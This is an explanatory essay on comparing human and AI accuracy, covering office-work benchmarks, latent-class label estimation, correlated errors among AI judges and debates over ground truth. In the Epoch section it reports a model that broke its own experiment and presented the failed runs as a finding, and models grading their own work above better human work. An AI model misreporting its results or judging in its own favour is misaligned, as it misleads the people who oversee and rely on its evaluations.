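The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled are old by AI standards, and a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output in more than 95% of the arrangements. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a 2026 reanalysis of the same literature, offers a possible reason: most of the studies gave participants little chance to learn when to rely on the AI. Human–AI combinations did somewhat better in studies that told people whether their decisions had been right. Explanations were associated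 with gains in studies that gave this feedback and with losses in those that didn't. But these comparisons are between separate studies, so other differences among the studies could explain the pattern.

People can also give their answers separately from the AI and let a formula combine them, so they don't have to decide when to trust the AI. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that included both people and models were more accurate than groups of either kind alone, because people and models tended to make different mistakes. Radiologists who treated an AI's estimate as independent of their own reading counted shared evidence twice.

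### Experts comparing office work

Most of the experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' review asked people to choose from a fixed set of options. In the few that asked them to create something, such as a text or an image, people using AI did slightly better than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = 0.19), though this could be chance. Much office work is similarly open-ended and can have many different good answers.

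*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) includes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience and based on their own work. For 220 of the tasks, other experts from the same occupation compared a professional's finished work with a model's, without labels showing which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The experts judged the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the test, to be as good as the professional's or better in 47.6% of comparisons.

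Patwardhan and colleagues measured how well two experts agreed by scoring each verdict 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if the expert preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. They defined agreement as 1 minus the absolute difference between the two scores. Agreement between experts averaged 70.8%. Two graders choosing among the three verdicts at random would reach about 56%, so the experts were far from consensus.

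An automatic grader based on GPT-5 agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, compared with 70.8% agreement between experts. The experts' own mistakes make the gap in accuracy look smaller than it is. If there are no ties, one piece of work is always truly better and all errors are independent, these rates imply that each expert is wrong in about 18% of comparisons and the grader in about 26%, a gap of 8 points rather than 5. The grader also agreed less with the experts on the work of OpenAI's stronger models, which Patwardhan and colleagues connect to models' tendency to favor their own output.

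The experts' disagreements probably came partly from taste, because they judged style and layout as well as accuracy. They agreed most about the weakest models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's.

Checking a model's work also takes time. In GDPval, a task took a professional 404 minutes on average, and an expert needed 109 minutes to assess a model's attempt. If the expert accepts the attempt with probability *w* and otherwise does the whole task from scratch, the expected time in minutes, ignoring the few minutes the model needs, is

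T = 109 + (1 − w) × 404

This is less than 404 minutes only if *w* is above 109/404, or about 27%. Experts preferred GPT-4o's work 12.5% of the time, so trying it first would have slowed them down. GPT-5, at 39%, would have cut the total by only 12%, to about 355 minutes, even though the model itself worked about 90 times faster than a person.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer makes the right decision. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave other experts a set of tasks that GPT-5 had lost to the professional, 23% of the new ratings favored GPT-5. In those cases, a reviewer who redid the work would have replaced a version that another expert preferred. In about 3% of the ratings, the expert judged GPT-5's work catastrophic, for example because it insulted a customer or gave a dangerous diagnosis. The harm from one such mistake, if a reviewer missed it, could far outweigh the time saved.

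### Twelve accountants and a perfect score

In October 2026, Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce data for AI developers, published a test in which accountants did much worse than an AI model. Barton (2026), in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, reports that 12 licensed accountants with an average of five and a half years' experience worked on four month-end closings. They had to find the right numbers in a company's files, do the calculations and deliver a table of results. They scored about 37% on average, and their best attempts reached about 90%. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts, in less than 10 minutes each, while most of the accountants' attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours.

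Barton had planned to measure how much AI helps accountants, but had to drop the idea because the AI's score was already perfect and accountants could not improve it. If Mercor had used a typical participant's figures as the answer key, a perfect model would have matched only about 37% of them.

However, the 37% reflects the design of the tasks more than the ability of accountants in general. Mercor had originally designed the tasks to make AI models fail, and they contained realistic but well-hidden requirements that built on one another, so missing one number could make much of a table wrong. If a final figure depends on ten such details, someone who catches each of them 90% of the time gets the figure right only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), while a model that catches each of them 99% of the time gets it right 90% of the time. The task writers had expected a junior accountant to score about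 30% and a mid-level one 55%, and the actual result was close to their estimate for a junior accountant.

Experts also produced the answers that the model matched. Barton writes that some tasks of this kind, including these, now take many experts tens of hours to build. The accountants in the study had no colleagues to ask and no knowledge of the company. One accountant working for an hour or two was a poor source of labels for these tasks, but a team with enough time was apparently a very good one.

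That conclusion also suits Mercor, whose business depends on AI developers continuing to pay teams of experts. The company chose the tasks and the scoring, and a striking result draws attention to its benchmarks. Barton does point out that the study left out client communication and other unstructured parts of the job. For another of its tests, APEX-Agents, Mercor used language models to help make the tasks harder. Epoch AI's *what do economic value benchmarks tell us* finds it unclear how far this took the tasks away from ordinary work.

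### Work held to an employer's standard

Epoch's own tests of office work came out very differently. The research group gave models tasks its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the work by hand against the standard it sets for employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, reported in October that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%. If an employee had submitted the work, Epoch would have rejected each piece or sent it back for revision.

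Some of the mistakes would be hard to catch with a list of criteria. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A grader who checked only whether the report contained a finding backed by data might have passed the report. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to learn from, but put so much into a chart that nothing in it was clear.

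*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. None of the six met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two are about level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Their predecessors had been close on both measures. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 on the index and Fable 5.1 at 164. The newer models' benchmark scores therefore did not reflect a large difference in how useful they were to Epoch.

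Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. If Epoch had left the grading to the models, its employees would have lost comparisons they deserved to win. A model that could see what was wrong with its chart would probably have drawn a better one. The models' preference for their own work is a more serious failure than the one in GDPval, where the automatic grader was only somewhat less reliable than an expert. The Open Proof Corpus similarly found that most models judge their own proofs less accurately than other models' proofs.

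Epoch's results also have weaknesses. One organization set the standard, and part of that standard is house style, which another employer might not care about. An employee's first draft might also fall short of 100%. Epoch had also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. If Epoch removes tasks once a model can do them, that selection partly explains why no model meets the standard on any remaining task. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor, though not of an employee, at analyzing a data center.

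### Written criteria and unwritten standards

Task length explains some of the difference between these results. In GDPval, models did best on tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as the tasks got longer. The Remote Labor Index tests AI on entire freelance projects, such as architectural designs and animations, and human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the result. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best model's acceptance rate had risen from 2.5% at the test's release to 15.8% by July 2026.

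Length can't be the whole explanation, however. People beat the AI at recognizing birds, which a person can do in seconds, but the model did perfectly on accounting tasks that took people up to three hours. A long task gives everyone more chances to make mistakes, so it favors whoever makes fewer at each step. The model made fewer in accounting, where the steps consisted of finding numbers and following detailed instructions.

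How much of the standard someone has written down seems to matter more. Patwardhan and colleagues tested this by cutting GDPval's instructions to an average of 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Hong and colleagues at Epoch likewise found that models did better on clearly defined coding and data analysis than on tasks that required judgment or picking up a pattern from examples.

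Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark from another company that sells expert data, includes a tax example that shows what such a standard can involve. A client who had moved out of her condo in August 2024 asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. US homeowners can usually exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from tax if they lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. An AI agent correctly told her that either date would qualify, but it did not mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, which could cost her a lot of money if the sale was delayed.

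The agent correctly answered the question Anna asked, but a good tax adviser would also have warned her about the deadline, because sales often fall through. An answer that omits the deadline can get full marks until the rubric includes it. Once an adviser has pointed it out, anyone can add it to the rubric, and a model can then check other answers for it.

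## Estimating the truth when people and models disagree

Others can confirm an error such as a missing deadline once someone points it out, but for many labels, nobody ever learns who was right. For example, two radiologists and an AI program may disagree about a faint shadow that no doctor will biopsy. Their labels across many cases still contain some information about who is usually right, because accurate labelers tend to agree with one another more often than with careless ones.

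A *latent-class model* is a statistical model used to find the labeler error rates that best explain how often the labelers agree. It assumes that every item has a true label, which is latent, or hidden, and that each labeler has some chance of giving each answer for each possible truth. On a yes/no question, these chances reduce to how often the labeler says yes when the truth is yes and how often the labeler says yes when the truth is no. The standard version also assumes that labelers make independent errors.

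### Three labelers and three agreement rates

The calculation is short if each labeler answers yes/no questions and errs equally often whether the truth is yes or no. For a labeler with accuracy *a*, let c = 2a − 1, so that *c* is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. Two labelers agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent and they agree on a fraction *g* of the items, multiplying out gives

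2g − 1 = c₁ × c₂

Take two humans, A and B, and an AI:

| Pair | Agreement (g) | 2g − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 71% | 0.42 |
| A and the AI | 77% | 0.54 |
| B and the AI | 81.5% | 0.63 |

Multiplying the two values that involve A and dividing by the third gives the square of A's *c*, which is 0.42 × 0.54 / 0.63 = 0.36. A's *c* is therefore 0.6, which means an accuracy of 80%. Dividing 0.42 and 0.54 by 0.6 gives 0.7 for B and 0.9 for the AI, or accuracies of 85% and 95%. These estimates put the AI well ahead of A and B, and they don't use any true answers.

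The square root of 0.36 could also be −0.6, which would make the three accuracies 20%, 15% and 5%. Both sets of accuracies produce the same agreement rates, so the statistician has to assume that the labelers are right more often than wrong. With only two labelers, there is one agreement rate for two unknown accuracies, so the error estimate for the Open Proof Corpus had to rely on the assumption that its judges were equally accurate.

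### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

Most labeling projects are messier. There may be more than two possible labels, labelers may overuse one of them, and few people label every item. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, published a method for such cases, which they developed for errors in patients' records. It alternates between estimating the true labels and estimating the error tables:

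1. Take the majority vote on each item as a first guess at its true label.
2. Using those guesses, count how often each labeler gave each answer for each true label, and how common each true label is.
3. Using those counts, calculate the probability of every possible true label for each item.
4. Repeat the counting with these probabilities in place of the first guesses, and continue until the numbers stop changing.

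Zhao (2026), in *Modeling Annotator Reliability and Label Noise (Part II)*, a university lecture, works through an example in which three people decide whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. One is an expert, one overuses "negative", and one answers at random. The expert calls a text positive and the other two call it negative, so the majority vote is negative. For each possible truth, the algorithm multiplies how common that label is by the chance that each person would have answered as they did:

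| Possible truth | How common | Expert says positive | Biased labeler says negative | Random labeler says negative | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.068 | 93% |
| Negative | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.003 | 4% |
| Neutral | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.002 | 2% |

The expert almost never calls a text positive when it isn't, so the expert's positive vote outweighs the other two votes. In the next round, the text counts as 0.93 of a positive text, 0.04 of a negative one and 0.02 of a neutral one.

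In Zhao's simulation of 80 texts, the algorithm got 79% right and majority voting got 71%, a difference of six texts. When Zhao replaced the random labeler with one who was right 70% of the time, the difference shrank to one text. The algorithm helps mainly when labelers differ a lot in quality.

An AI model can join such a panel as one more labeler with its own error table. Nothing in the algorithm favors humans, so it can give the AI more weight than any human. If the AI's error table shows that it is reliable on positive and negative texts but poor on neutral ones, the algorithm can discount only its "neutral" answers.

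### Two tests in two populations

Medical researchers often have only two tests to compare, an established one and a new one. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that two tests are enough to estimate the error rates of both if researchers give them to two populations with different rates of the disease. They also noted that a computer's diagnoses look worse than they are when researchers treat the physician's diagnosis as correct.

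They first count the unknowns. Each of the two tests has a false alarm rate and a missed case rate, and each of the two populations has its own share of sick people, which makes six unknowns. The people in each population fall into four groups: positive on both tests, on the first only, on the second only, or on neither. The sizes of any three groups, as shares of the population, determine the fourth, so each population supplies three numbers. Two populations supply six, enough to solve for the six unknowns. One population would supply three numbers for five unknowns.

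Hui and Walter tried this on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using results from 555 people in a southern US school district and 1,322 at a Missouri sanatorium. They estimated that the established test missed 3.4% of cases and the new one 3.1%. Other researchers had given both tests to 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, and found that the established test missed 3.0% and the new one 3.3%. The order of the two tests is reversed, but the differences are well within the margin of error.

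A hospital could do the same with a radiologist and an AI, using scans from a screening program and from a cancer clinic. The method assumes that each labeler's error rates are the same in both places, but tumors in patients who already have symptoms are probably easier to see. It also assumes that the two labelers' errors are independent, which Hui and Walter thought reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. A radiologist and an AI looking at the same image are much more likely to miss the same tumor.

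### What shared mistakes do to the estimates

In the three-labeler example, independent errors would make humans A and B both wrong on 3% of the items. If they are both wrong on 7.5% instead, they agree with each other 80% of the time rather than 71%. Their own accuracies and their agreement with the AI can stay exactly as they were. The formula now gives different results:

| Labeler | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate when A and B share mistakes |
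|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | 80% | 80% | 86% |
| Human B | 85% | 85% | 92% |
| AI | 95% | 95% | 88% |

The AI's estimated accuracy is now below human B's, although nobody's actual accuracy has changed. The statistician can't detect the error from the three agreement rates, because three unknown accuracies can fit them perfectly in either case. Torrance (1994) studied this problem in medical testing in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*. Two observers whose errors depend on each other look more accurate than they are, and a third, independent observer looks less accurate.

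The formula can overrate two related AI models in the same way. If a human is right 90% of the time and two models are each right 80% of the time, each model might agree with the human on 74% of the items. If both models are wrong on 16% of the items, rather than the 4% expected if their errors were independent, they agree with each other 92% of the time. The formula then estimates each model's accuracy at 96% and the human's at 76%. If the two models were identical, the formula would treat their answers as the reference standard, giving them 100% and the human 74%, the rate at which the human agrees with them.

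A fourth labeler can reveal that some labelers share mistakes without revealing which ones. Add a second AI to the panel, which agrees with A on 74% of the items, with B on 78% and with the first AI on 86%. No four accuracies can produce all six agreement rates if everyone's errors are independent. But two different explanations fit all six:

| Labeler | Accuracy if the humans share mistakes | Accuracy if the AIs share mistakes |
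|---|---|---|
| Human A | 80% | 86% |
| Human B | 85% | 92% |
| First AI | 95% | 88% |
| Second AI | 90% | 83% |

Either both AIs are better than both humans, or human B is the best of the four. Collecting more labels from the same labelers would measure the agreement rates more precisely but could not show which is right.

### Bounds instead of estimates

Xu and colleagues took a more cautious approach. They looked for an upper bound on the average human's accuracy and a lower bound on the model's, rather than estimating everyone's accuracy. If the model's lower bound is above the human upper bound, the model must be more accurate than the average human annotator.

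The ceiling comes from how often the humans agree. Two annotators who are both right always agree, so they agree at least as often as they are both right. If one being right doesn't make the other less likely to be right, they are both right at least as often as the product of their accuracies. It follows that

average human accuracy ≤ √(average agreement)

The average covers all pairs of annotators, including each annotator paired with themselves, where agreement is 100%. For three annotators who agree with one another 80% of the time, the average is 86.7% and the ceiling is 93%. Xu and colleagues also calculate a tighter ceiling without the self-pairings, which is √0.80, or 89%, in this example. With few annotators, this ceiling can be too low. On yes/no questions, a perfect annotator and one who is right 60% of the time agree on 60% of the items, so the tighter ceiling is 77%, but their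 average accuracy is 80%.

The main ceiling remains valid even when annotators make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes make annotators agree more often, which raises the ceiling and makes it harder for a model to qualify as better.

The floor on the model's true accuracy is its ordinary benchmark score, which is how often it agrees with the pooled human labels, such as a majority vote. This floor is valid if, wherever the pooled label is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the right answer as any particular wrong one. A model that has learned the annotators' shared mistakes can violate this condition. Suppose the pooled labels are 90% accurate, and a model is right 88% of the time but copies every mistake in the labels. The two then agree on 98% of the items, which puts the supposed floor ten points above the model's true accuracy.

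Xu and colleagues tested both conditions on computer-generated pictures of colored shapes and found that they held. Ten annotators and several image-recognition models had to pick the most common color or shape in each of 100 pictures. When the annotators' pooled answer about shapes was wrong, even the weaker of two models was right 58% of the time. But these models presumably learned from the pictures' known contents, so they could not have learned the annotators' mistakes.

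Xu and colleagues then applied the bounds to published results on two language tasks. One task was to judge the sentiment of a sentence from a film review, using two or five categories. The other was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Task | Ceiling for the average human | Tighter ceiling | Best model's floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, two categories | 96.0% | 93.9% | 97.1% |
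| Sentiment, five categories | 79.0% | 66.0% | 59.1% |
| Inference | 90.4% | 87.9% | 91.9% |

The best models passed both ceilings on two-category sentiment and on inference. Using the tighter ceiling and allowing for the limited number of test items, Xu and colleagues were at least 62% confident of this for sentiment and 99.99% for inference. The inference test had 10,000 items and the sentiment test only 1,821.

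Those percentages account for chance in the choice of test items but not for the possibility that the models learned human mistakes from their training labels. "Superhuman" here means only more accurate than the average single annotator, so a superhuman model can still be less accurate than the best annotator or than five annotators voting together. Xu and colleagues recommend verifying a small number of items to check the assumptions.

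### How often AI models make the same mistakes

Researchers increasingly use panels of AI models as labelers because they cost less than panels of people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

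Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more mistakes. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend across 130 models.

A vote among models, like a vote among human raters, can't correct a mistake that most of the voters make. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model matched the answer key on 98.4%, so errors in the key probably explain little of the agreement on wrong answers.

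Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, calculated how much a panel's votes are worth when its members share errors. The correlation between two judges' errors, ρ, is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges always err together. A panel of *n* judges with an average correlation of ρ then provides about as much information about an average error rate as this many independent judges:

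n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Hossain and colleagues made ten judges out of five small open models by giving each two kinds of prompt. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. Hossain and colleagues also tested three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. These were 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, hardly better than the best single model.

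Some of that correlation may come from wrong labels rather than from mistakes by the models. When a reference label is wrong, all the judges that answer correctly are marked wrong. If three judges are each truly wrong on 4% of yes/no items, with independent errors, and 4% of the reference labels are also wrong, the judges will appear to be 92% accurate with an error correlation of 0.46. Under the same assumptions, the correlation between one of these judges and a weak judge that appears to be 66% accurate would be only about 0.1. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.07 between leading and small models.

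This doesn't prove that wrong labels were responsible, since strong models may find the same items difficult. Hossain and colleagues checked the effect of wrong labels for the ten judges built on small models by flipping up to 10% of the labels at random, and the correlation barely changed. But those judges made so many errors of their own that a few wrong labels would matter little. When models seem to be wrong only 8% of the time, researchers need to verify the labels before concluding that the models share a blind spot. Wrong answer keys could also explain part of the trend that Kim and colleagues found among accurate models.

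Forecasting raises a similar difficulty. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Some correlation is unavoidable, because when an event surprises everybody, all reasonable forecasters are wrong in the same direction. The human range also comes from different research, so the gap is hard to interpret.

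An AI judge that shares mistakes with the models it grades causes the same problem as human labels. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for others. This raised the scores of models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the judge's company, and lowered the scores of more accurate ones.

### Mixing people and models

People and AI models may make less similar errors than labelers of the same kind, so a panel that mixes them can contain more information. *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn* (2026) suggests treating several models, differently worded prompts and human annotators as one panel, without taking any member's labels as the truth. A latent-class model can then estimate each member's error rates, with occasional human checks.

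More independent labels do not guarantee a more accurate majority vote, however. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small ones, the panel was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, compared with 1.4 for three leading models. Yet on the same items, the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, while the three models' vote was right 93.3% of the time. The small models made different errors, but they also made many more. A 2024 study, *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*, combined GPT-4's labels with crowd workers' in 16 ways, and only two were more accurate than GPT-4 alone. Labels from less accurate people can still help, but only if the method weights them correctly.

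### Allowing for difficulty and dependence

Labelers can make the same mistakes without influencing each other, because some items are harder than others. If every labeler is right on the easy half of a test and right 70% of the time on the hard half, each is 85% accurate overall. Independent labelers with that accuracy would agree on 74.5% of the items, but these labelers agree on 79%. With that agreement rate, the three-labeler formula would give an accuracy of 88%.

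GLAD, a method from 2009, estimates a difficulty for each item as well as a skill for each labeler. It assumes that even skilled labelers do little better than guessing on the hardest items. This fits a blurry photograph well, but not a trick question that most people get wrong in the same way, because labelers do worse than guessing on it.

Statisticians can also model the dependence directly. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, added a term for each pair of judges that measures how strongly their votes go together. When two judges tend to vote alike whatever the truth is, the method gives their agreement less weight. They tested it with six AI judges on three tasks:

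| Task | Simple majority | Weighted vote assuming independence | Best model of dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a passage answers a question | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| Whether a comment is toxic | 69% | 72% | 79% |
| Whether a summary is accurate | 60% | 61% | 68% |

The method learned from the judges' votes without any true labels. On toxicity, however, a comment counted as toxic if at least half of its human annotators had called it toxic, so the gain there shows that the method predicted human opinion better.

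Such a method works only if its assumptions about the dependence are roughly right. In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) found that if the errors of a panel of models may depend on one another in any way, the models' votes are compatible with any share of true labels from 0% to 100%. Even when the models agree closely, they could all be responding to some feature unrelated to the truth, such as a text's length.

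### Verifying a small sample

Chen and colleagues also show how outside checks restore some of the information. If a panel's combined verdict flags a fraction *w* of the items, and verified items show that it catches at least a fraction *s* of the true cases and clears at least a fraction *t* of the others, then the share of true cases lies between

(w + t − 1) / t and w / s

If a panel of models flags 30% of comments as toxic, and it correctly labels at least 90% of toxic comments and at least 90% of non-toxic ones, the true share of toxic comments is between 22% and 33%. This holds whether or not the models make the same mistakes. In an example with three models, Chen and colleagues roughly halved the width of the range by using each model's verified accuracy instead of only counting votes.

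Verified items can also decide between the two explanations in the four-labeler example, which thousands of extra labels from the same four labelers could not do. Human B and the first AI disagree on 18.5% of the items. If the humans share mistakes, the AI is right in 77% of these disputes, but if the AIs share mistakes, it is right in only 39%. If someone verified the answers in 50 randomly chosen disputes, the AI should be right in about 39 of them under the first explanation and 19 under the second, a difference too large to blame on chance.

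The checks have to come from a better source than the labelers, such as a biopsy or a careful search for evidence. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human labels as the starting point for a Dawid–Skene analysis of two AI classifiers. With only two classifiers, many sets of error rates can explain the votes, so the result probably depends heavily on the 400 labels. Any mistakes in those labels could carry over into the estimates for both classifiers.

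Verification is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to do less of it. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that a small budget of verified labels is usually more useful for measuring the reliability of every AI judge than for picking out the few most accurate ones. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) asks one model the same question repeatedly and accounts for correlation between the answers. The method can work without verified labels in favorable cases, but its estimates are then more vulnerable to error if the assumed form of the correlation is wrong.

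Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on how many verified labels an AI judge can save. Evaluators can collect many cheap verdicts from the judge and use a few verified labels to correct its bias. If the judge is no more accurate than the model under evaluation, this can at most halve the number of verified labels they need. An evaluation that would take 1,000 verified labels without the judge still takes at least 500 with it, however many verdicts the judge gives. A more accurate judge is hardest to find for the newest and most accurate models.

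## Labels that report a fact and labels that decide what is right

Verifying a sample of labels works only when there is a fact to check them against, such as a biopsy result that shows whether a shadow is a tumor. No test can show whether a user was right to prefer a friendly tone. Latent-class models assume that every item has one true label, so they have no true label to estimate for a preference like this.

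An *estimating label* reports a fact that doesn't depend on what the labeler says, such as "cancer" on a scan or a mathematician's mark that a theorem is proved. A *defining label* itself determines the right answer, as when a patient rates their own pain 7 out of 10 or a user asks for a formal tone.

A label usually reports a fact if every informed, careful rater could agree on it and still be wrong. Every radiologist in a study could call a pancreas healthy while it contained a tumor, and every referee of a proof could overlook the same sign error. But a user who has read two versions of a text and thought about them can't be wrong about which tone they prefer, so their label decides what the right answer is.

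Whether a label reports a fact or decides what is right depends on who gives it. A nurse who rates a patient's pain as 7 after watching the patient is estimating, and is wrong if the patient says 4. A rater who picks the reply that "most users would like" is also estimating, because users' tastes are a fact that a whole panel of raters can get wrong. The patient's own rating of today's pain stands because nobody else has a better measurement with which to correct it. The example is imperfect, since pain is arguably a fact about the patient, and people misremember last week's pain.

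A model can therefore become more accurate than the radiologist or the nurse. It might detect a patient's mistake, such as reading the scale backwards, but it cannot be more accurate than the patient's considered answer.

### Rulings that are final but can be wrong

Some labels count because of who gives them. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this with the official scorer of a game, in the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Without a scorer, the players apply the scoring rule themselves and mostly agree. A scorer whose rulings nobody can challenge settles their disputes, and in that sense "the score is what the scorer says it is". But the scoring rule stays the same, and the scorer has a duty to apply it. A cricket scorer who records a run when the batsman never moved has made a mistake, even though the ruling is final and the run counts.

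Hart contrasts this with an imaginary game called "scorer's discretion", in which the only scoring rule is the scorer's choice. In that game the scorer could never be wrong, and a player who announced the score could only be predicting the scorer's ruling. In an ordinary game, a player who announces the score applies the same rule as the scorer, but without the scorer's authority.

Real sports work this way. Rod Symington, a squash rules official, wrote that the referee's decision on the score is final "even if she is wrong". Softball's *Rule 11-Scoring* lets the scorer alone judge whether a batter reached first base through a hit or a fielder's error, but forbids scoring decisions that conflict with the playing rules. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* (Shiner, 2011) discusses a similar example from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. A sergeant ordered to take the five most experienced men on patrol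 can pick the wrong five, but if the orders allow any five, the sergeant's choice can be unwise or unfair but not incorrect.

Authority to decide is therefore separate from both fact and preference. A benchmark's reference standard has this authority because it determines every model's score, whether or not its labels are correct. Treating the standard as infallible as well turns the benchmark into a game of scorer's discretion, where the best strategy is to predict the labelers' answers, including their mistakes.

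### Whether there is one truth to report

Some researchers doubt that many labels report a fact. *Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) claims that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative" and closely tied to consensus. Its evidence comes from annotators who marked how two terms were related in medical sentences. One sentence linked gadolinium agents, used in medical imaging, to the disease nephrogenic systemic fibrosis. Some annotators chose "cause" and others "side effect", and most experts couldn't tell which the sentence expressed. The paper concludes that a dataset should keep the whole spread of answers. In its experiments, the spread stabilized only with at least 15 workers per sentence.

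They are persuasive about what the sentence means, but readers' opinions don't affect whether gadolinium causes the disease. In another of their examples, a sentence said that a physician had first identified "the relationship between" hemophilia and a joint disease. Medical experts marked this as "causes" because they knew that hemophilia causes the disease. Crowd workers read the sentence more literally and marked no relation. The experts were right about the medicine but had read something into the sentence.

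Consensus doesn't make a diagnosis true. When three retina specialists discussed their grades in the Google study of retinal photographs, they found disease in 22 eyes that most of them had first graded as free of it. The discussion changed the grades without changing whether the eyes were diseased.

The broad claim still has supporters. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed research from seven leading conferences and called the idea of ground truth a "positivistic fallacy" that treats disagreement as technical noise. *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth* (2026), a position paper, makes an equally broad claim in its title. People do construct reference standards, in the sense that somebody had to decide where one tumor grade ends and the next begins, but the tumor itself exists independently of that decision.

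Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, takes a more moderate position. Plank uses "human label variation" for differences between plausible labels, not for errors such as lapses of attention. In Plank's view, assuming a single truth makes sense where people largely agree, as they do on whether a picture contains a bird. It often doesn't make sense for questions such as whether a comment is toxic, or whether "I'm just mad at my agent" means yes or no as an answer to whether everything is OK.

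Agreement among labelers is an unreliable guide to whether a label reports a fact. Radiologists disagree about many shadows that have one correct diagnosis, and almost everyone might prefer the same joke even though there is no fact to discover. Plank acknowledges that separating errors from real variation is an unsolved problem.

The pattern of disagreement can help distinguish ambiguous texts from careless labeling. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) examined labels of political texts in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Annotators most often disagreed about whether a text was negative or neutral, which is understandable because Setswana speakers often criticize politicians indirectly. In later batches, agreement (kappa) fell from 0.92 to as low as 0.60, and confusion increased between all the labels. That looks more like annotators not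 paying attention than a change in the language.

### Describing opinions or applying a rule

The people who commission labels can often decide which kind they want. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish a *descriptive* approach, which asks annotators for their own opinions and keeps the disagreement, from a *prescriptive* one, which asks them to apply one view set out in written guidelines. They compared the two by giving the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 people:

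| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally find the post hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Telling people to apply criteria made a difference only when the criteria were detailed. The second group also tended to disagree about the same posts as the first, so its members probably relied on their own opinions instead.

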